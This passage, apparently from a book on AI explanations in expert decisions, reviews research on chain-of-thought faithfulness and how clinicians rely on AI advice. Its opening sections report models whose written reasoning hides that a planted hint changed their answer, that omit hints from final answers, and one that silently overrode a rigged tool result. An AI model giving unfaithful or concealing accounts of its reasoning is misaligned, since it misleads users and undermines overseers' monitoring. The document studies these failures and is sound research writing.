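A language model can state its reasons in sentences. Models trained for reasoning write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, often at length. Because the model has the chain of thought available while producing the answer, one might expect it to be a more faithful explanation than a chart that separate software makes afterwards.

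Researchers test this by planting a hint:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check, usually with another model as judge, whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) give the example of a model asked which ancient culture people once called the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chose the Mississippian culture, but switched to the Hohokam when the question included a Stanford professor's preference for that answer. In one sample response, the reasoning referred to respecting the professor's choice. In another, it simply presented the Hohokam as the temple-mound builders. A student who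 read the second response would learn a wrong answer and a false reason for it.

With the professor hint, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning cited the hint as an influence in 59% of the cases where the model switched its answer. The rate was 68% for a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, 47% for a Qwen reasoning model and 13% for the best model without reasoning training. When the hint was a user's follow-up that the answer seemed wrong, with the question "Are you sure?", the rate was near zero for every model.

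Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference between the two types of model. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them. The reward model has no record of whether a hint changed the answer, and it may score a confident false argument above an accurate account of wavering between answers. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of a reward model, it strongly preferred responses that did not mention the hint. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the developers' reward models.

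Another 2025 experiment, by Chen and colleagues, used six types of hint and found lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose developers publish the weights), using 498 questions from general knowledge and graduate science tests. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of them.

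DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, which is not good evidence of progress because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. The score also depends heavily on the choice of judge. In one of Young's two scoring methods, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, and three other models judged only the remaining cases.

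| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

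The result for the professor hint is the most relevant to experts. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases the stricter judge did not find it to include a statement that the model had relied on the professor. Suppose a senior colleague has written in the notes that the patient should have anticoagulants, and Dr Parker's hospital uses a language model to review the case. The model may adopt the colleague's view and support it with reasons about the clot. Dr Parker would then think she had two independent opinions when she had only one.

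The expert may not see the full reasoning either. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers may also leave out the hint because they are short. In either case, an expert who reads only the answer misses it.

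Real systems often find information in files instead of in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this situation on 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model received evidence that the user was liberal or conservative. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

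The researchers then took the answers that fitted the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor them. For all 15 models, the rate was lower when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference. The rate was also lower for all 15 models when they had to infer the preference.

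Some of these answers probably matched the preference by coincidence, since each preference had two sides and only 43% to 58% of answers matched it. Part of the gap may therefore exist because evidence from tools influenced the answers less. Still, Gema and colleagues' set-up is more realistic for a hospital, where a model would read most of a patient's history from the record. An old note in that record could affect a recommendation without appearing in the stated reasons.

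Both 2026 experiments used open-weight models, so they did not measure rates for the newest Claude and GPT models. The developers of those models expect written reasoning to become less informative. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write. They call these measures imperfect proxies but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

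### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written reasons are unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal state instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method in which one model describes the internal numbers in words and a second model rebuilds the numbers from that description. Both models are rewarded when the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals. Leaving out important information makes the match worse, which is a reason to expect the description to reflect the model's state, but the reward does not require each sentence to be true.

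In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code tool to solve it with. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would have assumed the figure came from the tool. The translated text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool returned anything, and a separate method of tracing the calculation supported this.

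The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. While Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, the description indicated a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned it back into numbers and used those to alter the model's state. The rhyme changed about half the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report a substantial rate of false claims in the translations. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text the model was reading. Claims about the general theme are more often right than specific details, and claims that recur at several points are more likely to be true. These rules of thumb are based on claims about that text, which anyone can check. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong in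 the same way and are harder to verify. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each set of numbers it translates.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable and that Anthropic already used such tools in monitoring its models, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's researchers treat the translations as leads and look for other evidence before trusting them. A hospital would have even less basis for showing a doctor one of these translations as the system's reason for recommending a treatment.

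### What an expert can check from outside

Dr Parker can also test a stated explanation by rerunning the case. If the screen shows that kidney disease lowered the score for the full dose, she can enter normal kidney function and see whether the score rises. If a colleague's opinion is in the notes, she can remove it and run the case again. She should first rerun the unchanged case a few times, because outputs can vary even when the input stays the same. In Chua and Evans's experiments, models switched answers about 1% to 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the hint.

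An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret. Suppose the threshold in the two-symptom example were 35 instead of 60. Removing either symptom would not change the recommendation, and Dr Parker might conclude that neither mattered, but removing both would reverse it. She therefore has to remove the cited facts together as well as one at a time. The altered case also has to be medically possible, since the network may behave oddly on combinations of facts that were not in its training data. This is a lot to do during a shift, so a hospital department could run the checks on a hundred past cases and give its doctors the results.

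If a language model cites a guideline, a clinician can check that it exists, supports the claim and covers patients like hers. These checks test the justification, but they don't show that the guideline was the model's real reason, because a model can attach a sound citation to an answer it reached in some other way. The citation is still useful because she can discuss it with the patient.

Some stated reasons also lead to predictions. Suppose PE-TER's explanation for the full dose is that the patient probably has another clot in a leg vein. An ultrasound scan of the legs can test this. If the veins are clear, Dr Parker can enter the result and run the case again. If PE-TER still recommends the full dose but gives a new reason, she has grounds to doubt that the suspected leg clot was the real reason for the recommendation.

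## What experts do with machine advice and explanations

Experts usually have a recommendation from the machine, perhaps with a heat map or a paragraph of reasons, and a few minutes to decide. Researchers study how experts respond mainly by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it.

### Two rates behind one accuracy figure

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. An expert can be good at one and bad at the other, so *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately, using two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Relative AI reliance is how often experts switch to the system's answer when their first answer was wrong and the system's was right. Relative self-reliance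 is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the system's was wrong.

The table shows three invented radiologists, each of whom disagreed with a clot detector on 100 scans. The detector was right on 70 of them.

| Radiologist | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 70 |
| B | 50 of 70 (71%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 70 |
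| C | 40 of 70 (57%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 70 |

All three have the same accuracy, although A accepted the detector's answer every time. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and the detector is right in only 40 of the next 100 disagreements, A will get 40 right, B about 69 and C about 83, provided they keep to the same two rates. If the detector improves instead and is right in 90, the order reverses, with 90 for A, 71 for B and 61 for C. A hospital that knew only the original accuracy figure could not tell which radiologists would do worse after either change.

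Küper and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each classified 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and the dermatologists took the advice in 139 of them (10%). In 569 cases the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487 (86%). The advice therefore corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82, a net gain of 57 in 5,352 answers, or about one percentage point. The gain could have been much larger, because the dermatologists passed up more than 1,200 corrections.

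Other clinicians defer to AI much more readily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, and their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of these cases. The rate was 66% among professors of otology and 84% among senior residents. With the AI's support, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The dermatologists' rates evidently don't apply to another branch of medicine, so there is little reason to expect them in courts or banks.

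Experts' reported trust in a system is also not enough to predict whether they will accept its advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Whether explanations help experts reject wrong advice

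*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians discount a recommendation that visibly rests on an absurd reason. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model supplied a rating for each of the three causes. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

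Without any AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps reduced this loss by only about 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

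The heat maps for the biased models showed the bias plainly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one in which the bright areas lie over the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of over the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. So even an explanation that correctly shows a system's bad reason may not help if the reader does not know what a bright collarbone means. The clinicians saw only a few cases, so they had no chance to find out over weeks that a model was unreliable, as they might have in a hospital.

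Other tests of heat maps have been no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they could hide a benefit in one group and a harm in the other. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports the two groups separately. Participants who received a heat map and a verdict on each X-ray gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, with students losing 9.6.

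Written reasons might be easier to check than a coloured map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. A control group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats.

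| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Wrong advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

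The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The table doesn't support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong advice just as often when it came with the reasoning as when it was a bare diagnosis. Some of the gain came from better advice, since the model got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

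The list of five diagnoses looks harmful when its first entry is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seems complete, so readers stop looking for other diagnoses. This result is surprising because doctors draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. It also rests on few cases, since the model was wrong about only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

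Training in the use of AI may not be enough to protect people from its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the errors' effect.

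### Too little weight and too much

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, whereas the experiments above might suggest that doctors trust AI too much. In their experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI lacked. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not.

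Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. The correct method is Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(D\mid x,a)}{P(\text{not }D\mid x,a)}=\frac{P(D\mid x)}{P(\text{not }D\mid x)}\times\frac{P(a\mid D,x)}{P(a\mid \text{not }D,x)}$$

*D* means the patient has the disease, *x* is what the radiologist observed and *a* is the AI's output. The last fraction is how many times as common that output is among patients with the disease as among those without it, comparing only patients for whom the radiologist would have observed the same thing.

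Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a high score. Among all patients, such a score is eight times as common with the disease as without it, and multiplying the odds by eight would give a probability of 67%. But the same shadow probably raised the AI's score. If, among patients with a shadow like this, the score is only three times as common with the disease as without it, the correct probability is 43%. A radiologist who multiplies by eight counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did treat the AI's predictions as independent of their own readings. The radiologists also gave those predictions too little weight, an error known as automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect both in its own experiment and in Agarwal and colleagues' data.

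Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a system's output when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. The clearest demonstration in Sánchez's review is an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that wrong advice often lowered performance and that experts were less susceptible to it.

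The same person can show both automation neglect and automation bias. A radiologist who gives every prediction half the weight it deserves loses much of the benefit of the good ones, and the bad ones can still mislead her. The experiments also differ in ways that push people toward neglect or bias. Dratsch and colleagues set out to win participants' confidence before misleading them, and a system in clinical use would not normally be wrong about 12 cases in 40. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from a machine.

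### Five years of software for detecting lung clots

Experiments leave out the consequences of real decisions and the years in which people get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a large American health system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. They collected 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, interpreted by 389 radiologists. Nearly half of the scans predate the software, and the comparisons between radiologists and the software use 53,880 of the later ones.

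Unlike PE-TER, this software only predicts whether there is a clot. When it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area.

Radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it flagged one. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rejection rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the software had marked as clear.

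Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the software's flags. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate was around 65% at the start, fell to 30% by year two and rose to about 50% by year five. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero, and at least a quarter of radiologists rejected no flags in any year. Some of this spread is probably due to chance. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans read 300 between them, or about seven each, and the software flagged roughly one scan in ten. A radiologist who saw one flag in a year and rejected it would have a rejection rate of 100%.

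Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men rejected 18.0%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between rejection and years of experience, but in Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI.

The software also logged whether radiologists moved the cursor over the key image before signing their report. The median radiologist did this for about a third of alerts, though some may have looked at the preview without hovering. The quarter who hovered least and the quarter who hovered most both rejected about 19% of flags, while a group in between rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered least bypassed the alerts, while those who hovered most examined the evidence and found reasons to reject the flags. This is plausible, but the log doesn't record the radiologists' reasoning.

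After the software arrived, the average radiologist read about twice as many of these scans per month, and the time from order to diagnosis barely changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, although the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% in their figures. The later period included the pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the figures are not good evidence that the software was harmful or that it was harmless.

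Follow-up scans give a limited view of who had been right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the software had analysed, 1,375 had another within 30 days:

| First scan | Second scan: neither found a clot | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: same disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Only the software found a clot | 65% | 31% | 0% |

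The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 48 patients in the first row and 26 in the second. A second scan is a poor test of the first, because a real clot may dissolve during treatment and a new one can form within a month. We therefore can't conclude from the 54% that radiologists were wrong in half of their overrides, or from the 31% in the second row that they missed those clots the first time.

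### Learning or automation bias

The share of flags that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%, possibly because they saw what happened to patients whose flags they had rejected and learned that the software was usually right. They may instead have stopped checking its flags properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct, and they add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

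The rejection rate cannot settle the question. Suppose, for example, that 85 of every 100 flags mark real clots and 15 are false alarms.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Total rejected | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 | 21 |
| Later, after learning | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Later, with automation bias | 7 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

Even with automation bias, the radiologists make fewer mistakes than in the first year, counting both the real clots they reject and the false alarms they accept. A hospital's results could therefore improve while its radiologists became worse at catching the software's errors.

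The hospital would need an independent diagnosis for each scan to tell the two apart. A panel of specialists could re-read a random sample without seeing the software's output or the original report. The sample should include scans on which radiologist and software both found nothing, since the 97% agreement could include scans on which both missed a clot. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews gives some reason to worry about such misses. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag, and their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

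Knowing what the radiologist thought before the alert would also help. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that reviewers can count changes from right to wrong. In the embolism study, radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, but the researchers had only the radiologists' final diagnoses. A hospital could also plant errors in a practice set of old scans and see whether its radiologists still caught them. Planting errors would be unethical with live patients.

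### What override rates show

An override is an expert's decision that goes against the system's output. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions, appear while a doctor is prescribing, and the range is a poor guide to how experts treat a system's diagnosis. The radiologists in the embolism study rejected about 16% of flags overall.

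A high override rate can be reasonable. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who overrode every alert would have been right about 88% of the time but would have dismissed every true warning. In the ear study, by contrast, the clinicians' final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's recommendation and in only 32% of those where they rejected it.

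Clinicians also override for reasons that have little to do with whether the advice is good. Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types:

- The clinician knows something that the system does not, for example that the patient has not been taking a prescribed drug.
- The clinician has the same information and judges it differently.
- The clinician agrees but has no time to act on the advice during this visit.
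- A rule of the clinic requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

In one example, a system recommends a particular drug for a patient with heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician accepts it because she accepts 95% of what the system recommends. By a simple count, two out of three support the recommendation, but only the experienced doctor has assessed it.

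Singh and colleagues work for a company that wants to train its system on overrides, and they have not yet published tests of their scheme. The example is still a good reason not to treat a low override rate as a sign of success. Override rates are easy to collect, and sudden changes in them are worth investigating. To find out whether its doctors override well, a hospital has to review a sample of cases and calculate how often the doctors followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

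### The Swedish mammography trial

Experts can do better with a system than without one, even if they undervalue good advice and sometimes follow bad advice. The best evidence is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial whose final results appeared in January 2026. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

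According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening caught 73.8%, and both were equally good at correctly clearing healthy women. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference was too small to show an improvement, but it met the trial's standard for being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

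MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so its results do not show how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Some of the benefit may have come from having a second reader examine the mammograms of the women most likely to have cancer, which does not require anyone to evaluate an explanation.

Simply giving doctors access to a system can achieve much less. In another randomised trial in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through six difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's tentative explanation is that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, while a doctor who wants to check a diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning.

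## Kinds of disagreement and who should give way

Two radiologists can reject the same output for different reasons. One thinks the software mislabeled a blur from the patient's breathing as a clot. The other agrees there is a clot but thinks this patient would be better off without treatment. Another reading of the scan could settle the first dispute but not the second.

### Whether a system can disagree

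Pozzi and colleagues count any difference between output and doctor as a disagreement. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, call such a difference a conflict and keep the word "disagreement" for some conflicts only. They give three examples from breast cancer detection:

- A doctor notes down the wrong information about a patient's earlier cancer treatment and plans a first-time treatment. The system's output correctly refers to the earlier treatment. This is a mistake by the doctor.
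- The system reports very late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints because it misread the images. This is a malfunction.
- The doctor finds no cancer and the system reports an early one. The doctor can see how it might have reached that result and isn't certain enough to dismiss it. This is a disagreement.

Kempt and colleagues would settle the first two conflicts in favour of the side that made no error. But a doctor in the middle of a case has only two different answers and doesn't yet know which of the three situations she is in. In the third situation, too, the patient either has cancer or does not, so one answer is wrong even if nobody was careless. The categories are probably more useful for reviewing cases afterwards than for deciding them.

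They hesitate to call every conflict a disagreement because a pattern detector has no grasp of what its patterns represent. People do not disagree with a parrot, they point out, when it repeats a sentence it was trained to say. If hospitals treated every odd output as a rival opinion, doctors would have to defend themselves against what may be an arbitrary feature of an image. But such systems now do much of the work of diagnosis, and Kempt and colleagues think it would be wrong to treat them as simple tools. They therefore set conditions for a "meaningful" disagreement:

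- The output is reasonable enough to deserve consideration.
- The doctor can understand how it came about, at least well enough to see an assessment of the evidence in it.
- The doctor can break the tie without the threat of blame for disagreeing and turning out to be wrong.
- The doctor has reasons for rejecting the output.

Dr Parker's case meets the first and last of these. Anticoagulants are the usual treatment for a clot, and she can cite the old bleed and the patient's fears. Whether she is safe from blame depends on her hospital.

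The second condition is the weakest. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, had already warned that people interpret a system's workings using their own assumptions. Dr Parker could look at a heat map over the clot and imagine a sensible argument for the full dose, even if the network had responded to the make of scanner. But she doesn't need to find an argument in the output to take it seriously. If a thermometer shows a fever in a child who seems to a doctor not to have one, the doctor should look again, although nobody thinks the thermometer has an opinion. How much weight an output deserves depends on how much more often it occurs when what it indicates is true than when it is false.

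### Evidence, weight, action and values

Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreements have several sources and that each calls for a different response. Their case contains at least four.

Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, because only she can talk to the patient. The remedy is to check the system's inputs and rerun the case with any missing facts.

The system and the expert may have the same evidence and weigh it differently. For example, PE-TER and the doctor may both have the record of the old bleed but disagree about how much it should count. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that a system can judge the severity of earlier bleeding without also considering what the patient would gain from treatment. Results from similar patients would help here, and another specialist might too.

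Two people can also agree on the chance of another clot and still recommend different actions, for example because only one of them expects monitoring to catch a growing clot in time. They disagree about what each option would achieve, and the answer depends partly on local facts, such as how quickly the patient could get back to the hospital at night.

Finally, they may differ about what matters to the patient. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* gives the example of algorithms that recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, when a patient might prefer the treatment with the least pain. Pozzi and colleagues note that both options in Dr Parker's case are cautious. The full dose guards against another clot, and monitoring guards against a bleed. A more accurate scan reader could not determine which of these the patient should fear more. The patient's view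 has special standing on that question, but not on related questions of fact. If the patient believes one in three people on these drugs has a major bleed, Dr Parker should correct the figure before asking what they prefer.

It makes sense to check for missing evidence first, because the other differences may disappear once both sides have the same facts.

The fourth kind works differently outside medicine. A patient may decide how much risk of bleeding to accept, but legislators and higher courts, not the defendant, decide how much weight a judge gives to public safety. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof settles whether a theorem is true, although mathematicians may still disagree about whether it was worth proving.

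### A worked example with one scan

A simpler dispute than Dr Parker's shows how two conflicting judgments combine. A system and a doctor disagree about whether a scan shows a clot. The figures are invented:

- 20% of patients like this one have a clot.
- The system flags 88% of clots (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 86% of patients without one (its specificity).
- The doctor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

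The system flags the scan. Of 10,000 such patients, 2,000 have a clot and 8,000 do not. The system flags 1,760 of the first group and 1,120 of the second, so the chance that a flagged patient has a clot is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.88}{0.2\times 0.88+0.8\times 0.14}=\frac{1{,}760}{2{,}880}\approx 61\%$$

The doctor, who has not seen the flag, finds no clot. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, she misses 176 of the 1,760 flagged clots (10%) and correctly clears 1,064 of the 1,120 false alarms (95%). The chance of a clot is now 176 in 1,240, or about 14%. This is lower than the initial 20% because her negative reading is stronger evidence than the system's flag.

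Whether 14% is enough to treat depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance of a clot, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has one and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

$$pB>(1-p)H,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10% and the patient should have the drugs. If the benefit is only three times the harm, the threshold is 25% and the patient should not. Two doctors could therefore accept every number about the scan and still disagree about the treatment.

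The philosophy of disagreement offers another way to combine the judgments. Epistemic peers are people equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. On the equal-weight view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should give both opinions the same weight. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" of this kind for doctors and algorithms that adds their probabilities together and rescales the result.

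In the example, the doctor's negative reading alone would imply a 2.6% chance of a clot, and the system's flag alone would imply 61%. The average is 32%, which is above both thresholds and more than twice the correct figure. Averaging may be reasonable when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Here the two readings are separate pieces of evidence, and a calculation must account for how strong each one is.

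### What happens when errors overlap

The 14% figure is correct only if the doctor's errors are unrelated to the system's, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Both may misread blurred scans or miss very small clots. The developer may also have trained the system on reports by doctors who share this doctor's habits.

In the last two columns of the table, the doctor and the system each have the same sensitivity and specificity as before. But the system now also misses 150 of the 200 clots she misses, and it also raises 300 of her 400 false alarms.

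| System | Doctor | Clot / no clot, unrelated errors | Chance of a clot | Clot / no clot, overlapping errors | Chance of a clot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | No clot | 176 / 1,064 | 14% | 50 / 820 | 6% |
| No flag | Clot | 216 / 344 | 39% | 90 / 100 | 47% |
| Flag | Clot | 1,584 / 56 | 97% | 1,710 / 300 | 85% |
| No flag | No clot | 24 / 6,536 | 0.4% | 150 / 6,780 | 2.2% |

The chance of a clot in the original dispute falls from 14% to 6%. A doctor with a 10% threshold who assumed the errors were unrelated would treat a patient she should have left alone. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because when both find nothing, the chance of a missed clot is more than five times as high as before.

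Nobody can work out the overlap from the two accuracy figures. To measure it, a hospital would need a set of scans that its doctors and the system had read separately, with a reliable diagnosis for each scan.

The same method can't settle Dr Parker's case. She and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, so the decision depends on the chance of another clot without treatment, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

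### The case for deference

Deference means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own because of the other's authority on the matter. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give an argument for it:

1. In some areas of medicine, AI systems will be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than human practitioners.
2. A practitioner who knows of such a source should treat it as an expert and align her verdict with it.
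3. Therefore, other things being equal, she should follow the system.

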